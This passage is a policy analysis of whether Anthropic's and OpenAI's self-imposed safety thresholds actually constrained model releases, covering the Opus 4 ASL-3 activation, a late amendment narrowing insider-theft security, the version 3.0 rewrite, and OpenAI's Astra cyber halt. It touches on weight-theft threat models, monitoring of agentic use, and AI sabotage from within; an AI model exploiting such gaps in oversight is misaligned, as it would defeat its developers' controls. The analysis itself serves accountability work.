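An outsider who knows only that the company complied and released its model on 10 June cannot tell which of three histories occurred. In the first, the company prepared early and may have spent five months on work it would otherwise have skipped, in which case the rule was binding on safeguards. In the second, the standard was undemanding, took less than three weeks to meet, and may have changed very little. In the third, the rule was about to delay the release by 40 days, and the company avoided the delay by changing the rule.

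### Telling the explanations apart

Early preparation produces plans, budgets, staff assignments and research results dated before the model was finished. Anthropic's work on misuse produced several of these, including the plans it published in October 2024 and the classifier paper of January 2025. Anthropic told Perrigo that the policy gave it an economic reason to build protections in time, because it would lose customers if the rule kept it from releasing new models. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said while the work was under way that "we really don't want to impact customers" and that the company was trying to be "proactively prepared".

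The policy gave Anthropic a second reason to start on security early. It set a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to it, by the time a model reached that checkpoint, even if the model posed no weapons risk. Some of the security work might therefore have happened on the same schedule without any concern about biological weapons.

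To show that a standard was undemanding, one would want to know which protections the company already had when it adopted the standard, and whether an independent assessor would have accepted a harder interpretation. In his account of the confusion over ASL-3 security, Karnofsky called the easier interpretation, which did not cover skilled insiders, achievable but not very ambitious. He thought the harder one was unrealistic in "the amount of time we ended up having".

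If he is right, whether the stop clause applied to Opus 4 depended on which interpretation Anthropic used. The company was ready under the easier one, but under the harder one it would have missed the date and needed an interim measure or a delay. Even a firm clause could have no effect if the company could choose an interpretation it had already satisfied.

Comparing Anthropic's security on 13 May 2025 with the ASL-3 wording in force that day would show whether the company lowered its standard. The next day, Anthropic amended the wording to exclude more kinds of insider, and described the change as a "minor revision". The amendment made no difference to the release if the company already met the older wording, but it may have prevented a delay if the company did not. Oliver Habryka thought that some of the ASL-3 security text had never been achievable, which favours the second possibility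 but doesn't establish it. An internal draft of the security assessment from April, or an auditor's notes from the same weeks, could settle the question, but Anthropic does not seem to have published any such document.

Different explanations may also apply to different protections. For the misuse filters, early preparation is a well-supported explanation, because the work was lengthy, costly and documented long before the release. For security, an undemanding standard explains more, and the public evidence does not show whether Anthropic also lowered it to avoid a delay.

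### Whether anything was late

There seems to be no public report that the ASL-3 work delayed the release of Opus 4 or any training run. Anthropic mentioned no delay when it announced the activation, and wrote that its approach had let it develop and refine the protections "before we needed them". Perrigo reported no delay either. Karnofsky had good reason to mention one in 2026, when he was explaining the old policy's drawbacks for the company, but he described distorted priorities and pressure on risk assessments and did not mention a late release.

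This silence is only moderate evidence. Outsiders know when Anthropic released Opus 4, but not when the model would otherwise have been ready. In the invented example, a model finished on 1 May with protections finished on 10 June would also come out on 10 June, after a 40-day delay that outsiders could not see. A pause in training would be even easier to miss. For a model it did not release publicly, Anthropic expected that it would probably share the evaluation details with the American government instead of publishing them.

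The protections appear to have been finished close to the release, which could mean that the release waited for them or, equally, that people worked up to a deadline. Karnofsky's remark about the time they "ended up having" suggests that the model's schedule set the deadline for security, but a few words are weak evidence.

Forecasters faced the same difficulty. The prediction market mentioned earlier was on whether the security commitments would halt Anthropic's scaling for a month or more. Its resolution depends on its creator and Evan Hubinger agreeing about what happened, with five other people in reserve in case they disagree. It was to stay open until Anthropic reached ASL-4 or both thought the answer would no longer change. One copy of the page shows a price of 11%, with 29 traders using play money.

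The creator added that the market would resolve no if Anthropic replaced its commitments with ones that were not clearly stronger, because the original commitments would have turned out not to matter. One trader worried that Anthropic might pause for a month or two, make a token safety improvement and resume, and that the market would still count this as a yes. The trader put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at about 5%.

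## How the rule was changed before and after the activation

Anthropic loosened its policy twice in the two months before it released Claude Opus 4, and replaced it nine months after the release. Because Anthropic writes the policy, it can always change a rule instead of breaking it. But some of the changes may only have corrected mistakes, since Anthropic had written much of the policy before anyone had tried to apply it.

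### Who can change the policy

Under version 1.0, Anthropic's board had to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had to record the change in the document before acting on it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post of October 2024, quotes both this procedure and the one that replaced it. Since version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have proposed changes, and the board has approved them in consultation with the Trust. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to publish each new text before it took effect, with a log of the differences. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may publish a new text on the day it takes effect.

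Anthropic must consult the Trust about changes to the rule, but neither the Trust nor any outsider has to agree to them. The Trust could have influence through the directors it appoints, but the journalist Garrison Lovely suggested in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that those appointments were behind schedule. TIME had reported that the Trust would choose three of five directors by November 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

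The procedure also sets no standard that a change must meet. The two people who propose changes also decide whether a model needs stronger protections and whether those protections are good enough. If they doubt that the company meets a requirement, they can improve the protections or propose rewording the requirement.

A self-imposed rule can therefore bind a company only while the company would lose no more by following it than by changing it. If a company would lose *K* by following the rule and *A* by amending it, and it wants to keep its losses down, it will accept the smaller loss, min(*K*, *A*). *A* includes staff time, internal arguments and damage to the company's reputation.

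Anthropic says that changing the policy takes substantial effort. When Lovely asked what a commitment meant if the company could go back on it, a spokesperson objected to the idea that Anthropic could update the policy at any time, and pointed to the approval process. Karnofsky, who spent a year pushing for version 3.0, made the same objection in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But version 2.2 came only 44 days after version 2.1, under the same formal procedure. The procedure evidently doesn't take a year, so most of the effort behind version 3.0 probably went into drafting it and persuading people, and changing one footnote requires much less of both.

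Procedure matters more when the requirements are vague. Version 2.0 replaced many specific protections with a written argument that the protections were sufficient. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* concedes that exact protections are hard to specify in advance, but objects that the new policy fails the "LeCun test". A policy passes this test if it would constrain a company that didn't share its authors' concerns. The test is named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that AI poses catastrophic risks. The post suggests strong outside auditing as a better procedure than a decision by two executives.

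### How the escape clause widened

Anthropic also gave itself a way to lower its protections because of what others were doing. As Williams and Freund point out, this escape clause became much broader in version 2.0:

| | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour can justify it | A "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state | Any other actor at the frontier of AI |
| What that actor must be doing | Scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent unless someone stops it | Passing a capability threshold, or being about to, without equivalent protections, so that the world faces a serious risk |
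| Why loosening would be acceptable | AI would help in the defence | Anthropic would add only a little to the risk |
| What Anthropic must do | Consult governments, and make its case publicly as far as possible | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and work to persuade the American government to act |

The clause in version 1.0 described something close to a wartime emergency. The later clause could cover ordinary competition between companies, and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government before using it. METR's model wording, which Karnofsky reproduces in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was stricter. It required a company to first exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

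The claim that Anthropic would add only a little risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose each developer that goes ahead has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year (an invented figure). With three developers, the total risk is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. With a fourth, it is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. The fourth developer adds about 1.9 percentage points, almost as much as the 2 points it would add on its own.

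Anthropic's model adds little risk only if its risks overlap with those of competitors' models. A terrorist who can already get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model gains little from Anthropic's. This reasoning works fairly well for weapons advice, but much less well for models that might act against their developers, because each such model is a new source of danger.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* supports the idea of an escape clause but objects to this condition. It argues that a careful developer trying to beat reckless ones should accept more risk of its own whenever that lowers the total risk. It also calls for Anthropic to promise a much more prominent warning if it uses the clause, perhaps including the number of deaths per year it expects to cause.

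Anthropic may have had grounds to use the clause in May 2025. Greenblatt thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed the ASL-3 threshold and had much worse protections. Anthropic would still have had to argue that its competitors posed a serious risk to the world. It added its classifiers instead of invoking the clause, which is some further evidence that the threshold was binding on safeguards. But using the clause would have required Anthropic to admit publicly that its own systems added to a serious danger. A company that wanted to relax a requirement therefore had good reason to amend the policy instead, which required no such admission.

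### Learning or avoiding a cost

A company that never revised its policy would end up following rules it knew to be mistaken, so a revision is not suspicious in itself. If the company would have made the same change even had the old requirement been easy to meet, it was correcting a mistake. Otherwise, it was avoiding the burden of complying. Anthropic accepts something like this distinction in version 3.0, where it says it will try not to lower its published safety goals simply because it can't achieve them.

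Outsiders cannot directly observe why Anthropic changed the requirement. But they can check whether the company cited anything it had not known when it wrote the requirement, what burden the requirement was about to impose, and whether the company disclosed if it was complying with the old wording. A company that is correcting a mistake usually has little to lose by saying whether it was complying.

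The timing of version 2.2 is weaker evidence than it seems that Anthropic was avoiding a burden. Version 2.0 took effect 219 days before the release of Opus 4, and version 2.2 took effect eight days before it. If Anthropic was equally likely to correct a mistake at any time in that period, the chance that it would do so in the last eight days was 8/219, or about 4%. If a company avoiding a burden would always wait until then, the timing favours avoidance over honest correction by about 27 to 1. But people read a rule most carefully when they are about to apply it. If half of all honest corrections come in the last eight days, the ratio falls to 2 to 1.

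One change in version 2.0 shows what learning from experience can look like. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months, and a commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* recalled that it had missed one deadline by three days. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months because, it said, frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It could hardly have known this before trying. The missed deadline was also only a minor embarrassment, so Anthropic had little to gain by changing the rule for that reason alone.

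### The insider amendment of 14 May 2025

Eight days before the release, Anthropic changed which of its own employees the ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing model weights:

| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Anthropic had to reduce | "Most insider risk" | Theft by employees who neither have access to systems that process the weights nor can request it |
| Insiders outside the standard | Highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Anyone who has such access or can request it, and anyone working for a state |

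Under version 2.1, an insider fell outside the standard only if they were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Under version 2.2, either condition was enough, and Anthropic classed insiders as sophisticated or basic by their access, regardless of skill. Even a careless engineer counted as a sophisticated insider if they had access to the relevant systems.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It feared that large numbers of people would get weapons advice from an unguarded model, and thought this more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, so employees added little to the risk. At AI R&D-4, the research threshold that also required ASL-3 security, Anthropic was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't depend on anyone stealing the model.

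Greenblatt disputed both parts of this argument. He thought thieves might take a valuable model for commercial reasons and that it might then spread to people who wanted weapons. A model that could automate junior research might also greatly speed up the work of a less careful developer that stole it. And ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model up to the ASL-4 threshold, including models far more capable than Opus 4.

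Greenblatt also thought the amendment weakened Anthropic's defences against outsiders. Criminal hackers often break into an employee's account and use that person's access. The standard still required strong protection against them, but Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could provide it without defending against misuse of its employees' access. He didn't know how many employees the exclusion covered, but guessed it might be a large share of the technical staff if it included everyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface.

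The change could also make it harder for staff to hold the company to its promise. An engineer can judge security fairly easily by imagining how they would steal the weights. But if the standard no longer requires protection against theft by that engineer, they can't learn much this way about whether the company complies.

Greenblatt mainly suspected that Anthropic had weakened the security requirement so that it could meet it. The company needed ASL-3 security as soon as it determined that it couldn't rule out the danger, and it had presumably made that determination before the last week. He asked why Anthropic would change the wording if its security already met the old version, and concluded that the company might have been out of compliance before 14 May.

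Greenblatt allowed for innocent explanations. Anthropic might have had measures that met the old standard for a while but were too expensive to keep. An extra security review might have found a problem late, and the company might have used temporary protections until it changed the policy. It was also technically possible that Anthropic decided Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after the amendment. Greenblatt hoped this wasn't so, because it would mean the company had decided in the last eight days, and he thought delaying an assessment until the bar was lower would be especially bad.

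Anthropic cited no new discovery in its changelog. It could have made the same argument about jailbreaks and insiders in October 2024, when it wrote the earlier version of the standard. It may have properly understood the argument only when it worked through the threats in detail, but it did not say so, nor did it say whether it had met the earlier version.

Karnofsky's later account of the confusion inside Anthropic makes it more likely that the company changed the rule to avoid a harder requirement. Version 2.1 listed employees among the attackers to stop and made only a narrow exception, which fits the stricter interpretation better than the easier one. Karnofsky thought the stricter interpretation was unrealistic. The amendment settled the disagreement in favour of the easier interpretation, so staff who had always assumed that interpretation could sincerely call the change minor.

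The amendment therefore looks more like an attempt to avoid the burden of compliance than a result of something Anthropic had learned, though the evidence falls well short of proof. The change may not have made Opus 4 much more dangerous. Greenblatt was somewhat sympathetic to the view that this kind of security mattered little at CBRN-3, and he did not think a temporary shortfall for Opus 4 was a big deal. He was more worried that outsiders had to take Anthropic's compliance on trust.

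The new wording soon caused another dispute. While version 2.2 was still in force, Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong that Anthropic was probably not meeting its security commitments. The policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, but Anthropic ran its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that an espionage team at one of these companies, with an executive's approval, would have virtually unlimited physical access to the machines holding the model weights.

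An Anthropic employee replied that the May amendment had put this threat outside the standard, because staff at those companies counted as insiders with access. Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, some with a background in computer security, and they all took "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic. He estimated that the employee's definition of a sophisticated insider covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while the people he had asked would have expected 50 to 100.

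Habryka admitted that the theft he described was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk in the next year at about 6%. The employee was concerned mainly with individuals and small groups of terrorists, and thought that theft by a cloud company added little to that danger. The dispute was over how much security Anthropic had promised, and these views, though reasonable, concern how much it needed. The employee offered to push for clearer wording in the next version, and took the episode as evidence that a policy should not contain so much detail.

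### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Opus 4 came out, Lovely accused the company of dropping that promise. He wrote in Obsolete that the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4, even though Anthropic was treating the model as an ASL-3 system.

A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 version had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. On LessWrong, an employee called the charge false and named CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as the thresholds. He added that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 for both and published the results.

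The employee was partly wrong, because the research threshold that required ASL-4 security was AI R&D-5, not AI R&D-4. If an employee could confuse the two, the numbering was a poor guide for outsiders.

The dispute depends on what it means to define a level:

| Part of the definition | 2023 promise | Position in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Define them before training ASL-3 models | The policy defined CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 |
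| Tests that would give a warning | Define them before training ASL-3 models | The policy named none, though Anthropic tested Opus 4 for higher thresholds and published results |
| Protections | Not separately listed in the passages Lovely cited, though "define ASL-4" might well include them | Security against states, with further details to come in a later version |

Anthropic had therefore kept the part about capabilities and had done some of the work on tests, without writing the tests into the policy. It had not worked out the protections. Version 2.0 also changed the meaning of "ASL". In 2023, the term could mean a class of models or a set of protections, but from October 2024 it meant only the protections. Under that definition, a list of dangerous capabilities does not define ASL-4.

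Anthropic had dropped the promise openly, though not prominently. Version 2.1 of the policy took effect 52 days before the release. In its changelog, Anthropic announced that it would no longer commit to defining tests for the next level in advance, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. Lovely later corrected his article to say that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from Anthropic's page of past versions, discussed the change. The main page did not mention it.

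Anthropic's reason was that dangerous capabilities don't naturally fall into numbered levels. This is a real finding, and the company's table of thresholds supports it. A model might be able to replace a junior researcher without being any better at helping a state build weapons, so one sequence of levels can't describe both abilities. Anthropic could also have learned this by trying to define the levels.

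But this reason doesn't explain why Anthropic stopped naming tests in advance, because it could have named them separately for each threshold. By then it had also warned that its next models might need ASL-3, so it had reason to expect that it would soon have to keep the promise. If the promise had stayed in place, Anthropic would have had to finish the definitions quickly or train Opus 4 in breach of it. The change therefore corrected a real problem and also removed a deadline. Removing the deadline probably helped Anthropic only modestly, since it was already running tests for the higher thresholds and could have published a rough definition without delaying the model for long.

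### What version 3.0 removed and kept

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the implied promise to stop. Anthropic explained that it had committed under the old policy to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and that it now thought this could make the world less safe. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It described this as a collective action problem that had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

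Anthropic now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A "strong argument" in the last column means a written case that the danger is under control:

| Capability | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument covering individuals and small teams |
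| Helping expert teams make new weapons worse than past catastrophes | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | A strong argument covering well-resourced groups, probably with security against states |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Publish what it knows about the systems, its monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry it out |
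| Compressing two years of AI progress into one | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, alignment tests, and reports with outside review | A strong argument covering the most capable states, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. It promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap as well, listing goals that it will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. If the company justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks its competitors already create, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. That gives the Trust more power over such a decision than it has over the policy itself.

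Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. A model like Opus 4 would not qualify, however much it helped someone build a weapon. Williams and Freund note that the policy doesn't say clearly whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep even the commitments that don't depend on what other companies do.

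According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started with strong future protections, which the company could lower if competitors did not match them. The new policy starts with weaker protections, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. They note that the escape clause always made the old commitments conditional in principle. Even so, a company that starts with weak protections can keep them by waiting, without having to act and explain itself as it would to lower strong ones.

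### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky's case in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* begins with the thresholds above CBRN-3. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would cross CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 within two years. Many people understood the policy to require protection against state attackers once a model crossed either threshold. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

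The stricter standard also failed to motivate people as ASL-3 had. The work on misuse filters had a difficult but reachable target, while the goals for ASL-4 were "daunting and abstract". The company could gamble on unlikely technical breakthroughs, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have been extremely damaging, which created the pressure on risk assessments that Karnofsky had felt.

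He did not think a pause by Anthropic alone would persuade anyone else to stop. The company would probably have to pause when it could not show that its models were safe, long before it could show others that they were dangerous. People would take the pause for a false alarm, which might make it easier for competitors to raise money and recruit staff. He also thought that a company winning the race is better placed to call for an end to it. He could imagine future circumstances in which stopping alone would be right, but not clearly enough to write them into a binding rule.

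Karnofsky's view of the race differs from the one in the policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a collective action problem, each of two developers would most like to race while the other holds back, but prefers both holding back to both racing. A promise to stop if the other stops might therefore help. Karnofsky said the present situation doesn't fit this model, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity.

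He seems to mean that those companies would rather race even if everyone else agreed to stop. In that case, no conditional promise can change their behaviour, so he expected the new commitments about competitors to do little good or harm. He led the rewrite, which Anthropic presented as a response to a coordination problem, but he didn't think better coordination was the answer. He acknowledged that people at the company gave different accounts of what had changed, and believed they were all honest.

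Part of his case passes the test for learning. He learned how wide the grey zone was from the long uncertainty about Opus 4, and he could learn how the higher thresholds distorted risk assessments only by working under them. But in 2023 he already doubted that anyone could protect model weights from states if powerful AI came soon, and hoped that people would "figure something out". He also said the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

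The rest of Karnofsky's case was openly about the burden on Anthropic. The company would have had no reason to drop its promise to protect against states if keeping it had imposed no burden. Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that the burden would have brought very little safety. An impartial person could share that judgement of the rule's merits, but the company making it would also have lost revenue and its place in the race by keeping the promise.

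His account is also good evidence that the old stop clause had some force, since Anthropic would not have needed to spend a year removing a limit that would never have held it back. Anthropic expected the clause to slow it down at the higher thresholds and decided that amending it would be less of a burden than obeying it. At ASL-3 it had made the opposite choice about the misuse filters, which were expensive but achievable.

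Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company needed its escape clause. He rejected this because staff would have had two incompatible plans for what to work on, and because other developers would have learned from a last-minute change to discard their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Changing the rule early was more candid than waiting, but it also meant that nobody would find out what Anthropic would have done when the old rule required it to stop.

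### A broken or a corrected promise

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and then use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, because a company relying on the escape clause would have an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was false. They also valued the Risk Reports, particularly because these could cover models Anthropic used internally but had not released.

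They remained concerned that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their policies without adding transparency. Anthropic still set its own goals and judged its own progress. They thought it could easily have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for the Roadmap or board approval for releasing very capable models. They also argued that if only regulation could solve the collective problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

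Habryka agreed with Karnofsky that the old security goals were unachievable. He wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had told Anthropic staff this for years, and that they had mostly dismissed him. He thought their confidence had misled other people too. Because Anthropic had committed to keeping its model weights from China, he said, some people had assumed in their plans that American companies could do so.

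Habryka did not think the unrealistic goals excused the company from its promise. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. The text had always allowed amendments, but he recalled that people who pointed this out were often dismissed or insulted. He therefore considered the change a meaningful breach of promise, though he found Karnofsky himself clear and consistent.

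Evan Hubinger, whose earlier comments Habryka had quoted, replied that he had been describing the policy as it was then written. He had always argued that scaling policies would work mainly by becoming regulation. He now thought such regulation extremely unlikely, so he agreed that people should expect less from the policies.

Habryka replied with the analogy of a website operator who assures a worried user that the site's privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. The assurance was accurate when the operator gave it, but the user had wanted to know what would happen to the messages.

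The analogy fits what people heard from Anthropic's staff, but it fits the written policy less well, because the policy had included an escape clause since 2023. Karnofsky accepted Anthropic's share of the blame but wanted readers to judge each revision on its merits. Someone can accept his argument that version 3.0 is the better policy and still agree with Habryka that the company broke its word. The quality of the new policy also does little to help other developers and governments decide how far to rely on Anthropic's next promise, because that depends on what Anthropic does when a promise becomes hard to keep.

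## Later thresholds and pauses at Anthropic and other developers

In July 2025 OpenAI made a decision much like Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as "High" in biology under its own safety framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe biological harm. OpenAI added safeguards as a precaution and went ahead with the release.

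OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets a High and a Critical level for each. A model reaches High in biology, which is close to CBRN-3, if it gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a High model, but it can keep developing one under suitable security. It can therefore avoid a delay, as Anthropic did, by finishing the safeguards before the release date. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching High in biology and described the extra testing and security it planned.

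Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 under ASL-3, after concluding that neither model had reached the higher CBRN-4 or AI R&D-4 thresholds. With Opus 4.5, it warned that these thresholds were becoming harder to rule out confidently, partly because the model did well on tests meant to give early warning. By Opus 4.6, most of the automated tests of research ability were no longer informative, and Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of its staff.

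Doubt had been enough for Anthropic to add protections to Opus 4, but growing doubt about the next two thresholds did not have the same effect. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic needed only a written case about misaligned goals on top of its existing security, but for CBRN-4 it expected to need the unfinished ASL-4 protections. Karnofsky described pressure to declare that models lacked the capabilities for these higher thresholds, so a sceptic has some reason to trust the later clearances less than the May 2025 decision.

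In September 2026, under the rewritten policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the threshold for helping people make existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but not the one for new kinds. The lower threshold commits the company to keeping or improving protections it had already used for over a year, so reaching it gave Anthropic no reason to pause.

### Claude Mythos Preview

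Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but not because of a threshold. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a limited set of partners for cyber defence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had at first kept from the public entirely. He thought a general release would have given attackers previously unknown ways into essentially all the world's software.

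In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The rewritten policy, like version 2.2, had no threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic's most restrictive release decision concerned a danger its thresholds didn't cover. This counts against the idea that a company can list the important dangers in advance. It also shows that a company may hold back a valuable product when no rule requires it to, which makes it harder to show that a rule caused a similar decision elsewhere.

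Anthropic withheld the model from customers but used it internally. It began using an early version on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect, and later reported that its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data. Withholding it from customers reduced the danger from malicious customers, but did much less to prevent someone from stealing the weights or the model from acting harmfully inside the company.

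When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, the policy does require it to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the company failed to do this when required. Even if the post is right, the requirement could have delayed Mythos only for as long as it took to write the discussion.

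In June, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class as Claude Fable 5. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes it as a separate option with additional classifiers and other safeguards, and notes that Anthropic had not found it easy to produce a version it could release. In practice, the restriction resembled a conditional pause on general release, except that Anthropic had not written down the condition beforehand.

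### What OpenAI must do at the Critical level

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had cyber thresholds. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important real-world systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

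At this level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well as at release. It must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This requirement applies to all three fields. On paper, it is stronger than Anthropic's May 2025 stop clause because it doesn't offer interim measures as a first resort.

But the clause requires a halt only until the safeguards are "specified". OpenAI can therefore end the halt by deciding what the safeguards should be, which may take much less time than building them. A separate rule then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Together, the rules seem to mean that all work stops until OpenAI sets a standard, and then only work that meets it may continue.

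OpenAI's framework gives little detail about what a Critical standard would contain. It refers readers to appendices with examples of suitable controls for the High level, but not for the Critical level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. As with Anthropic and ASL-4, this left OpenAI open to the criticism that it could fit the standard to what it could already meet. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on LessWrong, found the structure more sensible than the previous version's, but objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the safeguard sections generally don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs.

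OpenAI's framework also has no rule-out standard like Anthropic's. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more tests. But OpenAI also requires extra safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach the Critical level, without waiting for proof that they have. The group only makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

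OpenAI also gave itself an escape clause. It may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must say publicly that it is doing so, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. The last condition is stricter than anything in Anthropic's escape clause, which didn't require the company to stay more protective than its competitors.

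### Astra reaches the threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model Astra had done well enough on internal tests that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security requirements. The requirements included isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

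Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. According to Paganini's *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns* (2026), no AI company had previously announced slowing development of a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

Eleven days later, OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, but a "significant number" of workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure environments. Safety and alignment work would move first. OpenAI wrote that raising its security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

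OpenAI settled the question of Astra's abilities on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Its evidence was much more direct than Anthropic's for Opus 4. Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it built an attack that broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

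OpenAI judged on the same day that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In its tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work.

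OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Two months later, it gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model it designed for security research, and rated this model Critical too. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* mentions no halt before that launch. OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own halt clause

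On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra once it found the model to be Critical, unless it had specified a suitable standard by then. OpenAI never announced a complete stop, and it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the finding.

OpenAI can argue that it already had a standard. The requirements it announced on 7 August determined which work staff could continue, and it had strengthened them by the end of the month. On this view, it met the two rules together by stopping the work that fell short and continuing the rest. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't compare the requirements with a Critical standard written before OpenAI needed one.

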